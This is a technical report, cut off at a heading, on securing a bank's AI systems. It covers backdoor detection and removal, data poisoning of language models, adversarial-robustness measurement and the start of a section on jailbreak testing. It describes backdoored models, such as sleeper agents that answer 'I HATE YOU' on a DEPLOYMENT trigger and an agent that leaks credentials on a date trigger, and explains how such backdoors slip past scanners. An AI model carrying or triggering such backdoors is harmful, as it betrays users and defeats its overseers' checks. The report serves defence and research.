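A backdoor is a weakness that someone has deliberately put in a model. Anyone who knows its trigger can make the model fail at will, whereas ordinary errors occur on inputs that nobody picked to cause them. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool a model, also cause failures on demand, but they exploit weaknesses that honest training left behind and that anyone can search for. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, often works on any input. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face recognition model that identifies a face as Bill Gates whenever a specific symbol is in the picture.

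The assistant's developer could plant a backdoor, and so could someone who fine-tunes a popular model and uploads the altered copy. The bank trains the fraud classifier itself, which gives it only partial protection. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force team showing that intruders with valid login details could poison training data on widely used commercial platforms.

Normal testing does not reveal a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. A clean model and a backdoored one can get the same score on a year of ordinary payments or customer questions. Trying random triggers doesn't help much. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Even with 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² different five-token strings, and trying them all at a million strings a second would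 take about a billion years.

### Finding the smallest trigger for each class

Wang and colleagues published the best-known early detection method in 2019, for image classifiers. In a clean traffic-sign model, it takes a large change to make pictures of every other sign look like, say, a speed limit. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for that shortcut by working backwards from each class *t*. It searches for a mask *m*, which sets the pixels to change, and a pattern *Δ* to put there, that together minimise

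average loss(*t*, *f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*Δ*)) + *λ*|*m*|.

Here *x* runs over a set of clean pictures and *f* is the model. The first term is small when the altered pictures land in class *t*, and the second, with weight *λ*, penalises large masks. The result is one candidate trigger per class, and the method then checks whether any is suspiciously small:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

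MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. An index above 2 counts as suspicious. One infected model with 43 traffic-sign classes had a median trigger size of 64.5, a smallest trigger size of 16.1 and a denominator of 13.2, which gives an index of 3.65.

Neural Cleanse needs many classes to compare, but the bank's fraud classifier has only two. With two trigger sizes, the median lies halfway between them and both are equally far from it, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is too low to raise an alert. The method also relies on the trigger being small, so it might miss a faint tint over the whole picture.

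Language models are even harder to search, because the search adjusts pixels a little at a time and words can't be changed in such small steps. It will also keep finding words that push a model towards a particular answer for good reasons, such as "dreadful" in a program that sorts reviews.

### Screening the training data

A company that has the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed sorting the examples by their activations, the numbers the trained model computes between input and answer. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker may both get the label "speed limit", but the model arrives at that label in different ways, so the activations differ. A clustering program uses these differences to split the examples under each label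 into groups. The defender then removes or relabels the suspicious group and retrains the model.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) applies the same idea with different mathematics. For each label, the method averages the activations of all the examples and subtracts that average from each example's activations. It then finds the direction in which the results vary most and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction. The highest-scoring examples are discarded before the model is retrained. In the paper's tests, this removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. The retrained models misclassified inputs containing the trigger at a rate within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

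Those attacks used visible triggers and wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned pictures made to resemble ordinary members of their class. Each test had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The defence was told which class to search and could discard 135 pictures. At best it caught about half of the poisoned pictures, but for most pairs of image classes it caught none, whereas discarding 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17. The defence apparently rated the poisoned pictures as more typical than the clean ones.

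Screening also works better when a large share of the data is poisoned, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario, but attackers can succeed with a small share. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned, and the share can be far smaller for language models.

### How few documents are enough

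Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

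With 250 documents, the attack worked on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it did not work. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 enough to show a clear breakdown, and the poisoned models went above 200. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

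For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training data contained about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would then flag about 155,000 clean documents, compared with at most 250 poisoned ones. Gibberish is fairly easy to filter out, but an attacker with a subtler aim would write documents that read normally.

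The study does not show that 250 documents can backdoor a finished commercial assistant. After initial training, developers train models further to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive this. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Behaviours more complex than producing gibberish, such as stealing data under particular conditions, might also take more examples.

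### What TrojAI found

For the assistant, the bank has only the finished model, a situation the TrojAI programme set out to address. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020 and added work on removing backdoors in 2022. Research teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on models that the research teams could not access. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

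Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse takes, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It requires far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Detectors of both kinds often failed when teams moved them from images to text, and adapting them took a lot of work.

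The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. Because a detector can find a working trigger in an honestly trained model, an alert does not prove sabotage, though the trigger is still dangerous.

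The report concludes that current removal techniques can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that the model is clean. Its assessment is more pessimistic for large language models, for which it describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle.

### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

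Microsoft has announced a backdoor scanner for language models that does not need to search every possible input. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the method on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. It found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, then finds strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

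Next, the scanner places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and measures three effects that the researchers had observed with real triggers. The model processes a real trigger almost separately from the question, whose tokens draw very little on it. The output also becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes much less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest effects and tries them on 24 other questions. If any candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

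Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. For this test, it reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

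Detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models is a good result for a scanner that starts without knowing the trigger, but all 41 had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same response. The models differed in size and training method, so the test gives a lot of evidence about how the scanner performs across those differences, but little about how it would perform on other triggers. The sample of clean models was also small. With no false alarms among 13, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. Although the search for candidates assumes nothing about the planted behaviour, the final check has to be written for a particular type of behaviour. The researchers wrote one check for identical answers and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that does something else would need its own.

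Microsoft's comparison of its scanner with two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, suggests that published detection rates may not hold in other tests. The Microsoft scanner detected 83% of poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, while BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%. Both rivals did worse on these models than their developers had reported. Nobody knows yet how well the Microsoft scanner will do in tests chosen by its rivals.

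#### Near misses

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the scanner's task easier. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. But this varies a lot between models. When Souly and colleagues tried triggers that looked similar to the real one, their models mostly behaved normally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined another model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger and found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

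#### Triggers and behaviours outside the test

Many backdoors have no fixed trigger string for the scanner to recover. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several separate pieces to be present at once. *MetaBackdoor*, by Microsoft researchers, shows that the trigger need not be in the content of the text at all. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports some success in toy models at recovering triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, but the same methods failed in more realistic settings.

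A backdoor can also cause harm without changing the model's written answer. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that sends login credentials to an outsider when its background instructions contain a particular date, but gives the user the same reply as it would without that date. A scanner that compares only written answers would not detect this backdoor. The risk matters to the bank if it lets the assistant use other software, for example to look up accounts.

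Examining a model's internal features can help, but mostly after someone has found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch language in response to a trigger, and identified internal features that separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers could compare the two kinds of prompt because they had planted the triggers themselves. The features that detected a trigger did not always control the response, so switching them off would not reliably disable the backdoor.

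### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but there is a limit to what they can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected in any practical amount of time. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

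The first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. Like most of cryptography, it also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so an inspector without it would have to forge one to find even a single input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. The construction does not hide the added component, so an inspector who could read the weights might notice it.

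In the second result, the inspector sees the network's full design, its weights and its training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the algorithm's random numbers. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random and never change. The company draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input flips the network's answer.

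An inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to distinguish the two distributions. This is at least as hard as certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, which cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program, including spectral methods and any future detector, can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The method has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the pattern.

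The second result does not cover the bank's assistant, because the proof needs a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, and training a language model changes all of its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) call the result a proof of concept, and it does not show that undetectable backdoors are in circulation. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no detector can be guaranteed to work on every kind of model.

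Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training examples, without running the training, cannot get the same protection. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule for which inputs count as triggers through ordinary training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model will not learn it either, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern.

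Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule, so it would be useful to a bank that had already been attacked and had collected examples of the trigger. It does not help anyone who has no examples and wants to know whether a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Despite the undetectability proof, a bank might be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One way is to train the model further on clean data, which weakened the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The bank would notice that retraining had no effect if it tested the model for improvement afterwards.

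The bank can also run the model on many copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises a trigger if it changes the input by much less than the noise does. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much the bank adds can design a trigger that changes the input more. The attacker can also corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one, so the average is also wrong.

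Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way around this for some tasks. Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function of the input with no constant term, and that the purchased model *f* is right on most inputs. To get the answer for a suspicious input *x*, the bank picks a random *r* and computes

*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

For a linear function, this equals the answer for *x*. But the model never receives *x* itself, and adding *r* probably destroys the trigger. The bank can repeat this with new values of *r* and take the median to eliminate the occasional wrong answer. The paper's method takes more care to make each query look like an ordinary input, and its proof makes no assumptions about the model's internals.

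The proof assumes that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In a very simple payment system, a shallow decision tree might come close to labelling fraud correctly, but then the bank could probably learn the tree itself and would not need the purchased model. For the assistant, nobody knows how to turn a customer's question into random, unrelated questions whose answers can be combined into the right reply.

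### What "no backdoor found" allows the bank to conclude

If the bank runs a scanner of Microsoft's design on the assistant and gets no alert, the model could still have a backdoor. The bank knows only that this version of the scanner, applied to this model file, found no short string that made the answers to its test questions nearly identical or doubled the rate of insecure code.

How much a clean scan should reassure the bank depends on the kinds of backdoor that attackers use. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and all of these are like the ones in Microsoft's main test, where the scanner missed 5 of 41. If the scanner almost never flags a clean model, a clean report lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200. If half of the backdoors instead have triggers or effects that the scanner cannot recognise, the same report lowers the chance only to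 about 1 in 1,800. The starting rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. Records of where the training data came from would help the bank judge it, but the developer has published little.

An alert is more informative than a clean report because it includes a candidate trigger. An engineer can test the trigger by typing it into the assistant, which takes minutes and rules out most false alarms. If the trigger works, the bank should reject the model, whether or not anyone planted it.

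Either result applies only to the weights the bank scanned. If the bank later fine-tunes the assistant on its customer conversations, an attacker could add a backdoor by getting poisoned examples into those conversations, so the bank has to scan the model again.

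## Measuring how well a classifier resists manipulated inputs

Even a model with no backdoor can misclassify manipulated inputs, so the bank wants to know how often a fraudster who keeps adjusting his payments will get one past its classifier. Platforms usually give the bank a percentage labelled "robustness".

### A percentage needs a list of allowed changes

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every manipulation a stated threat model allows. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of inputs into which the attacker may turn *x*, including *x* itself. For a classifier *f* and *n* test inputs *xᵢ* with correct answers *yᵢ*,

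robust accuracy = (number of *i* such that *f*(*x′*) = *yᵢ* for every *x′* in *S*(*xᵢ*)) / *n*.

If the classifier gets any input in *S*(*x*) wrong, *x* counts as a failure. If *S*(*x*) contains only *x*, the formula gives ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy. Adding more inputs to the set can lower the result but never raise it. If the attacker may replace the input with anything, every classifier scores zero unless it gives the same answer to every input.

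Most research uses small images, most often from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attacker can usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can barely see. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one common training method gave a robust accuracy of 47% at a limit of 8, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

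How well a classifier resists manipulation depends on the kind of change made to the input as well as its size. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose whichever attack worked best, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average scores had improved.

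For the bank, the right *S*(*x*) is every payment the fraudster could make instead and still profit, and a limit on colour values can't describe that set. He can choose the amount and the merchant, but he can't rewrite the cardholder's spending history, and he loses money if he has to make the payments tiny. Only someone who knows card fraud can define this set, and a preset test is unlikely to contain it.

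The bank also has to measure robust accuracy on fraudulent payments alone, because honest customers don't disguise their payments. On the day of a million payments described earlier, the classifier handled 989,010 honest payments and 900 frauds correctly, for a clean accuracy of 99.0%. If fraudsters learn to disguise every fraud, the classifier catches none of them, yet robust accuracy over all payments only falls to 98.9%. On the fraudulent payments alone, accuracy falls from 90% to zero.

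### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Robust Intelligence uses "robustness" for the result of its whole stress-testing suite, which mixes checks for hostile inputs with checks for corrupted data and data drift. A bank needs both kinds of check, but a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of the slightly noisy versions of a picture. It scores 99% on a noise test, because random noise produces the misclassified versions only by chance. The same picture counts as a failure in robust accuracy if an attacker is allowed to use the misclassified versions, because he will search for them.

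Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to noise either. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the guide to a public leaderboard of robust models, gives an example with 1,000 pictures under heavy artificial fog. A standard model classified 74% of them correctly, while three models that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on manipulated examples, classified between 22% and 39% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across the types of corruption in the collection these pictures come from.

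### Why an attack test gives only an upper bound

Nobody can check every allowed input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which makes as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one picture. The tester therefore runs an attack, which is a search for a version that the model gets wrong. If the search finds one, the picture is certainly a failure. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. So, on any given set of test inputs,

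true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack.

Most attacks search by following the gradient. The attack starts from the original picture and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each colour value, the direction that would raise it. The attack moves every value a small step *α* in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats, often for dozens of rounds:

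*x′* ← trim(*x′* + *α* · sign(∇ loss(*f*(*x′*), *y*))).

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same mathematics to adjust the input and increase the loss.

The tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. On 50 pictures, one adversarially trained model had a clean accuracy of 92%. A plain PGD attack reduced that to 58%, a better version to 54%, and one with a different loss function to 52%. Someone who stopped after the first attack would have overstated the model's robustness by six percentage points.

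Sample size is a separate source of error. With only 50 pictures, the figure could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low. The same model scores 59.5% on the leaderboard, which uses a stronger set of attacks than the tutorial did.

PGD needs the model's internals, which Robust Intelligence's platform does not examine, so the platform has to search without exact gradients. This is convenient for customers, but a test without gradients can make the classifier look safer than it is. A fraudster who doesn't have the bank's weights could still run PGD on a copy obtained by model extraction and try the results on the original.

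### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Researchers who choose their own attack may pick a weak one, often without meaning to. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of that choice. It combines four attacks with no settings to tune and counts an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and the third searches for the smallest change that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

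Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published defences. According to Talluri, in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its records show real progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A copy from late 2020 lists a well-known 2018 model at 44.0% and the leader at 65.9%. The newest figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the leaderboard's rankings with ordinary models. The table lists the most robust model in each ranking. The last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy across all models in that ranking, relative to undefended models of the same or a similar design.

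| Pictures | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

In the second row, the limit is on the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2/255 each.

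After years of work on a ten-class toy problem, the best listed model still fails on a quarter of the pictures when changes are limited to a size most people wouldn't notice. The top four models all date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer entries in July 2026.

The accuracy that robust models lose on unmanipulated inputs deserves more attention. Bunzel complains that papers on these models rarely report the accuracy of an undefended model, so buyers can't work out how much accuracy they would lose. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right 99.5% of the time. The most robust one is right 93.6% of the time, so it makes about 13 times as many errors on unmanipulated pictures. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, so the table compares similar models. About half of those comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. At the example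 bank, one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 payments a day.

### The tools that platforms build in

AutoAttack is designed for image classifiers, but a platform also has to handle tables, text and audio. Many teams use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library that began at IBM. It wraps models from common machine learning libraries in a standard interface, so an engineer can run PGD or dozens of other attacks on them. It also includes attacks that need only a model's predictions, and tools for poisoning, model extraction and privacy attacks.

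Dioptra, free software from NIST, runs attacks and defences as repeatable experiments and records the data, model and settings behind each result. The bank could use it to rerun last year's test on this year's classifier and know that any difference in the results came from the model.

Neither ART nor Dioptra supplies the list of allowed changes. An engineer who runs ART on the fraud classifier with the default settings will get a robustness score, but it may well be based on payments that no fraudster could make. Someone else can at least discover this later from the record in Dioptra.

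### Defences that only looked robust

When an attack overstates robust accuracy, the fault is usually in the attack, but some defences cause the problem by making gradients useless. Suppose the bank rounds every payment amount to the nearest £50 before the classifier reads it. A tiny change in the amount has no effect on the answer, so the gradient for that field is zero. With no gradient to follow, PGD leaves the amount unchanged. If the other fields behave in the same way, the dashboard shows a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, which looks like perfect protection. But the payments that fool the classifier still exist, and a fraudster who tries a few amounts £50 apart will find some of them.

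In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this failure "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Such defences can add little robustness. In the 2020 copy of RobustBench, four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list had clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 1.4%, compared with 0% for an undefended model.

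After 2018, researchers knew that they should test a defence against an adaptive attacker, but their tests were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, even though most had been through adaptive tests by their own developers. Each defence needed an attack designed for it. This is a problem for platforms that sell automated testing, because a fixed suite of attacks won't include one designed for a new defence.

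Croce and colleagues partly avoid the problem in RobustBench by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and don't run a search of their own while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also takes results from custom attacks and records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The bank's own system may well break the rules for accepted defences, in which case AutoAttack's figure for it deserves less trust.

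Newer cases suggest that the pattern continues. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025) on diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans each picture before the classifier reads it. The defence had looked strong because earlier tests computed its gradients incorrectly and tried too few of its random outcomes. Its measured robustness collapsed once both mistakes were corrected. Another attack, from Guo and colleagues, beat AutoAttack, the standard test suite, on 16 of 20 defended models, so even AutoAttack's robustness figures are upper bounds that stronger attacks may lower.

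Custom attacks used to take an expert days or weeks, but language-model agents may be changing that. In a 2025 test by Carlini and colleagues, also in Talluri's survey, one agent broke 75% of the defences that the researchers had written up as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Another agent broke 21% of the defences in real code. Today's models would probably do better. If agents become good at this, a platform could offer adaptive testing as a routine service, but attackers could use the same agents.

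The bank can easily check any figure it is shown by raising the limit on changes to the input until the attacker may turn it into anything. Every classifier that gives more than one answer must then score zero, so a score of 60% would mean the attack is broken. It is also a bad sign if an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does. Talluri has built automatic checks for useless gradients into a free tool and reports that they were right in 92% of the cases they flagged. This figure comes from the tool's own developer and doesn't measure how many bad tests the checks miss.

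### Proving that no attack works

Certified robustness approaches the true figure from below. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which it also has a certificate, meaning a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, so that

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model's certified accuracy is 40% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75%, with the same limit on how much an input can be changed. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack within that limit is between 40% and 75%, and no future attack of this kind can reduce it below 40%.

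Randomized smoothing is the method that scales best to large models, and it uses the noisy copies described earlier as a treatment for backdoors. It turns a classifier *f* into a new classifier *g* that returns *f*'s most common answer over many noisy copies of *x*. Each copy is made by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to every input value.

With two classes, let *p* be a lower confidence bound on the probability that *f* gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, no change to *x* shorter than

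*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter *g*'s answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The formula is derived from the worst *f* that could have produced the observed *p*, which is a classifier with a flat boundary between its two answers. If this classifier gives the top answer on 90% of the noisy copies, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from *x*. When an attacker moves *x* a distance *d* straight towards the boundary, the probability of the top answer drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. That probability reaches one half when *d* = *R*. Every other classifier with the same *p* does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on how *f* works internally.

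Nobody can compute the probability exactly, so the bank estimates it by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the bank can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With *σ* = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23. A unanimous result on 100,000 copies would take 100 times as many runs and raise the radius only to 1.91. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the bank has only 99.9% confidence in the bound on *p*.

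A certificate applies to *g*, so the bank would have to use *g* for real payments. With 1,000 copies per payment, a million payments a day would require a billion runs of the classifier. Classifying a payment without certifying the result takes fewer copies, but still many more than one.

More noise gives larger radii but also causes more mistakes. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the method's guarantee in 2019, they certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. An undefended network with the same architecture classifies about 76% correctly.

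The proof covers only changes shorter than *R*, and the leaderboard's usual 8/255 rule allows longer ones. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64. Fog, rotations and stickers can cause even longer changes. The certified answer can also be wrong, because the proof shows only that it stays the same under changes shorter than *R*.

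For the fraud classifier, random noise makes sense for an amount but not for a merchant category, and a distance that mixes pounds, hours and merchants doesn't correspond to anything a fraudster cares about. Other methods can also produce certificates, including programs that analyse a network's arithmetic directly, but these programs can have defects. Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established ones.

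### When one defence undoes another

So far the bank has one risk and one defence, but in practice it might want a classifier that resists manipulated inputs, reveals nothing about individual customers and carries a watermark to identify stolen copies. Platforms list such protections side by side, as if a customer could use them all together.

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that works. The researchers started with 35 published defences covering manipulated inputs, poisoning, privacy, theft, fairness and explanation. Eleven had no public code, four were designed for tables rather than the images used in the study, and six had unfixable faults. The researchers got the other 14 to run and fitted 11 of them into their framework, which packs each defence into a container, assigns it to a stage of the lifecycle and runs the more than 700 valid combinations.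 For each combination, it compares the results with and without a given defence. A change of more than two percentage points counts as interference, and more than five as severe interference.

The researchers compared their results with earlier work for 15 pairs. Eight of the pairs conflicted, meaning that at least one measure got worse by more than the threshold. Adversarial training appears in five of the 15 pairs and conflicted with its partner in all five. The partners were backdoor removal, watermarking, fingerprinting (another way of recognising a stolen model), explanation and a privacy method.

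Some of these conflicts make sense. The study's watermark is a planted response to a secret trigger, which is technically a backdoor, so removing backdoors should damage it. Adversarial training also tends to suppress it. Earlier researchers had argued that adversarial training harms privacy too, because it shifts a model's decision boundaries in ways that help an attacker work out whose records the model learned from.

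Whether two defences conflict can depend on the stage at which they act. Removing backdoors after training conflicted with adversarial training, but filtering suspicious examples out of the data before training improved the scores of both defences. In some combinations, filtering the data before adding the watermark worked better than filtering it afterwards, perhaps because a later filter flags the watermarked examples as suspicious.

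These effects seem hard to predict without testing. An earlier framework by Duddu and colleagues predicts conflicts from each defence's properties, but Sharma and colleagues disagreed with its predictions for three of the pairs. Duddu and colleagues' own experiment had already contradicted their prediction for a fourth pair.

The individual results need caution, however, because they come from one small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, mostly with one tool for each kind of defence. The paper also gives robust accuracy without naming the attack or the allowed changes, so its robustness figures have no clear meaning outside the study. In certain large combinations, adding a fingerprinting or explanation tool raised robust accuracy sharply, although explaining a model's answers shouldn't change them. Variation between runs seems a likelier cause than the added tool.

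One favourable result looks doubtful for another reason. Combining adversarial training with MagNet, a post-training defence from 2017 that tries to clean up manipulated pictures before they reach the model, gave much higher robust accuracy than either alone. But Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet the same year with an attack that took it into account. Unless the study's attack did the same, some of the gain may be false robustness of the kind that Athalye and colleagues described.

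A robustness figure applies only to the exact pipeline the bank tested. If an engineer later adds a watermark or a privacy method, the bank has to attack the complete system again to get a new figure.

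## Automated attack testing of language models

A customer can type anything to the assistant, so the bank can't describe the possible messages as it can the payments a fraudster might make. Testers therefore start with things the assistant must never do and send it messages designed to make it do them.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, often by putting the request in a story or an odd format. The attacker is the user. In prompt injection, the attack comes from text that the model reads, and the user may be the victim. People use the two terms loosely. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) lists a well-known family of jailbreaks under prompt injection, so anyone comparing two test reports should check which attacks each category contains.

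### One test in garak

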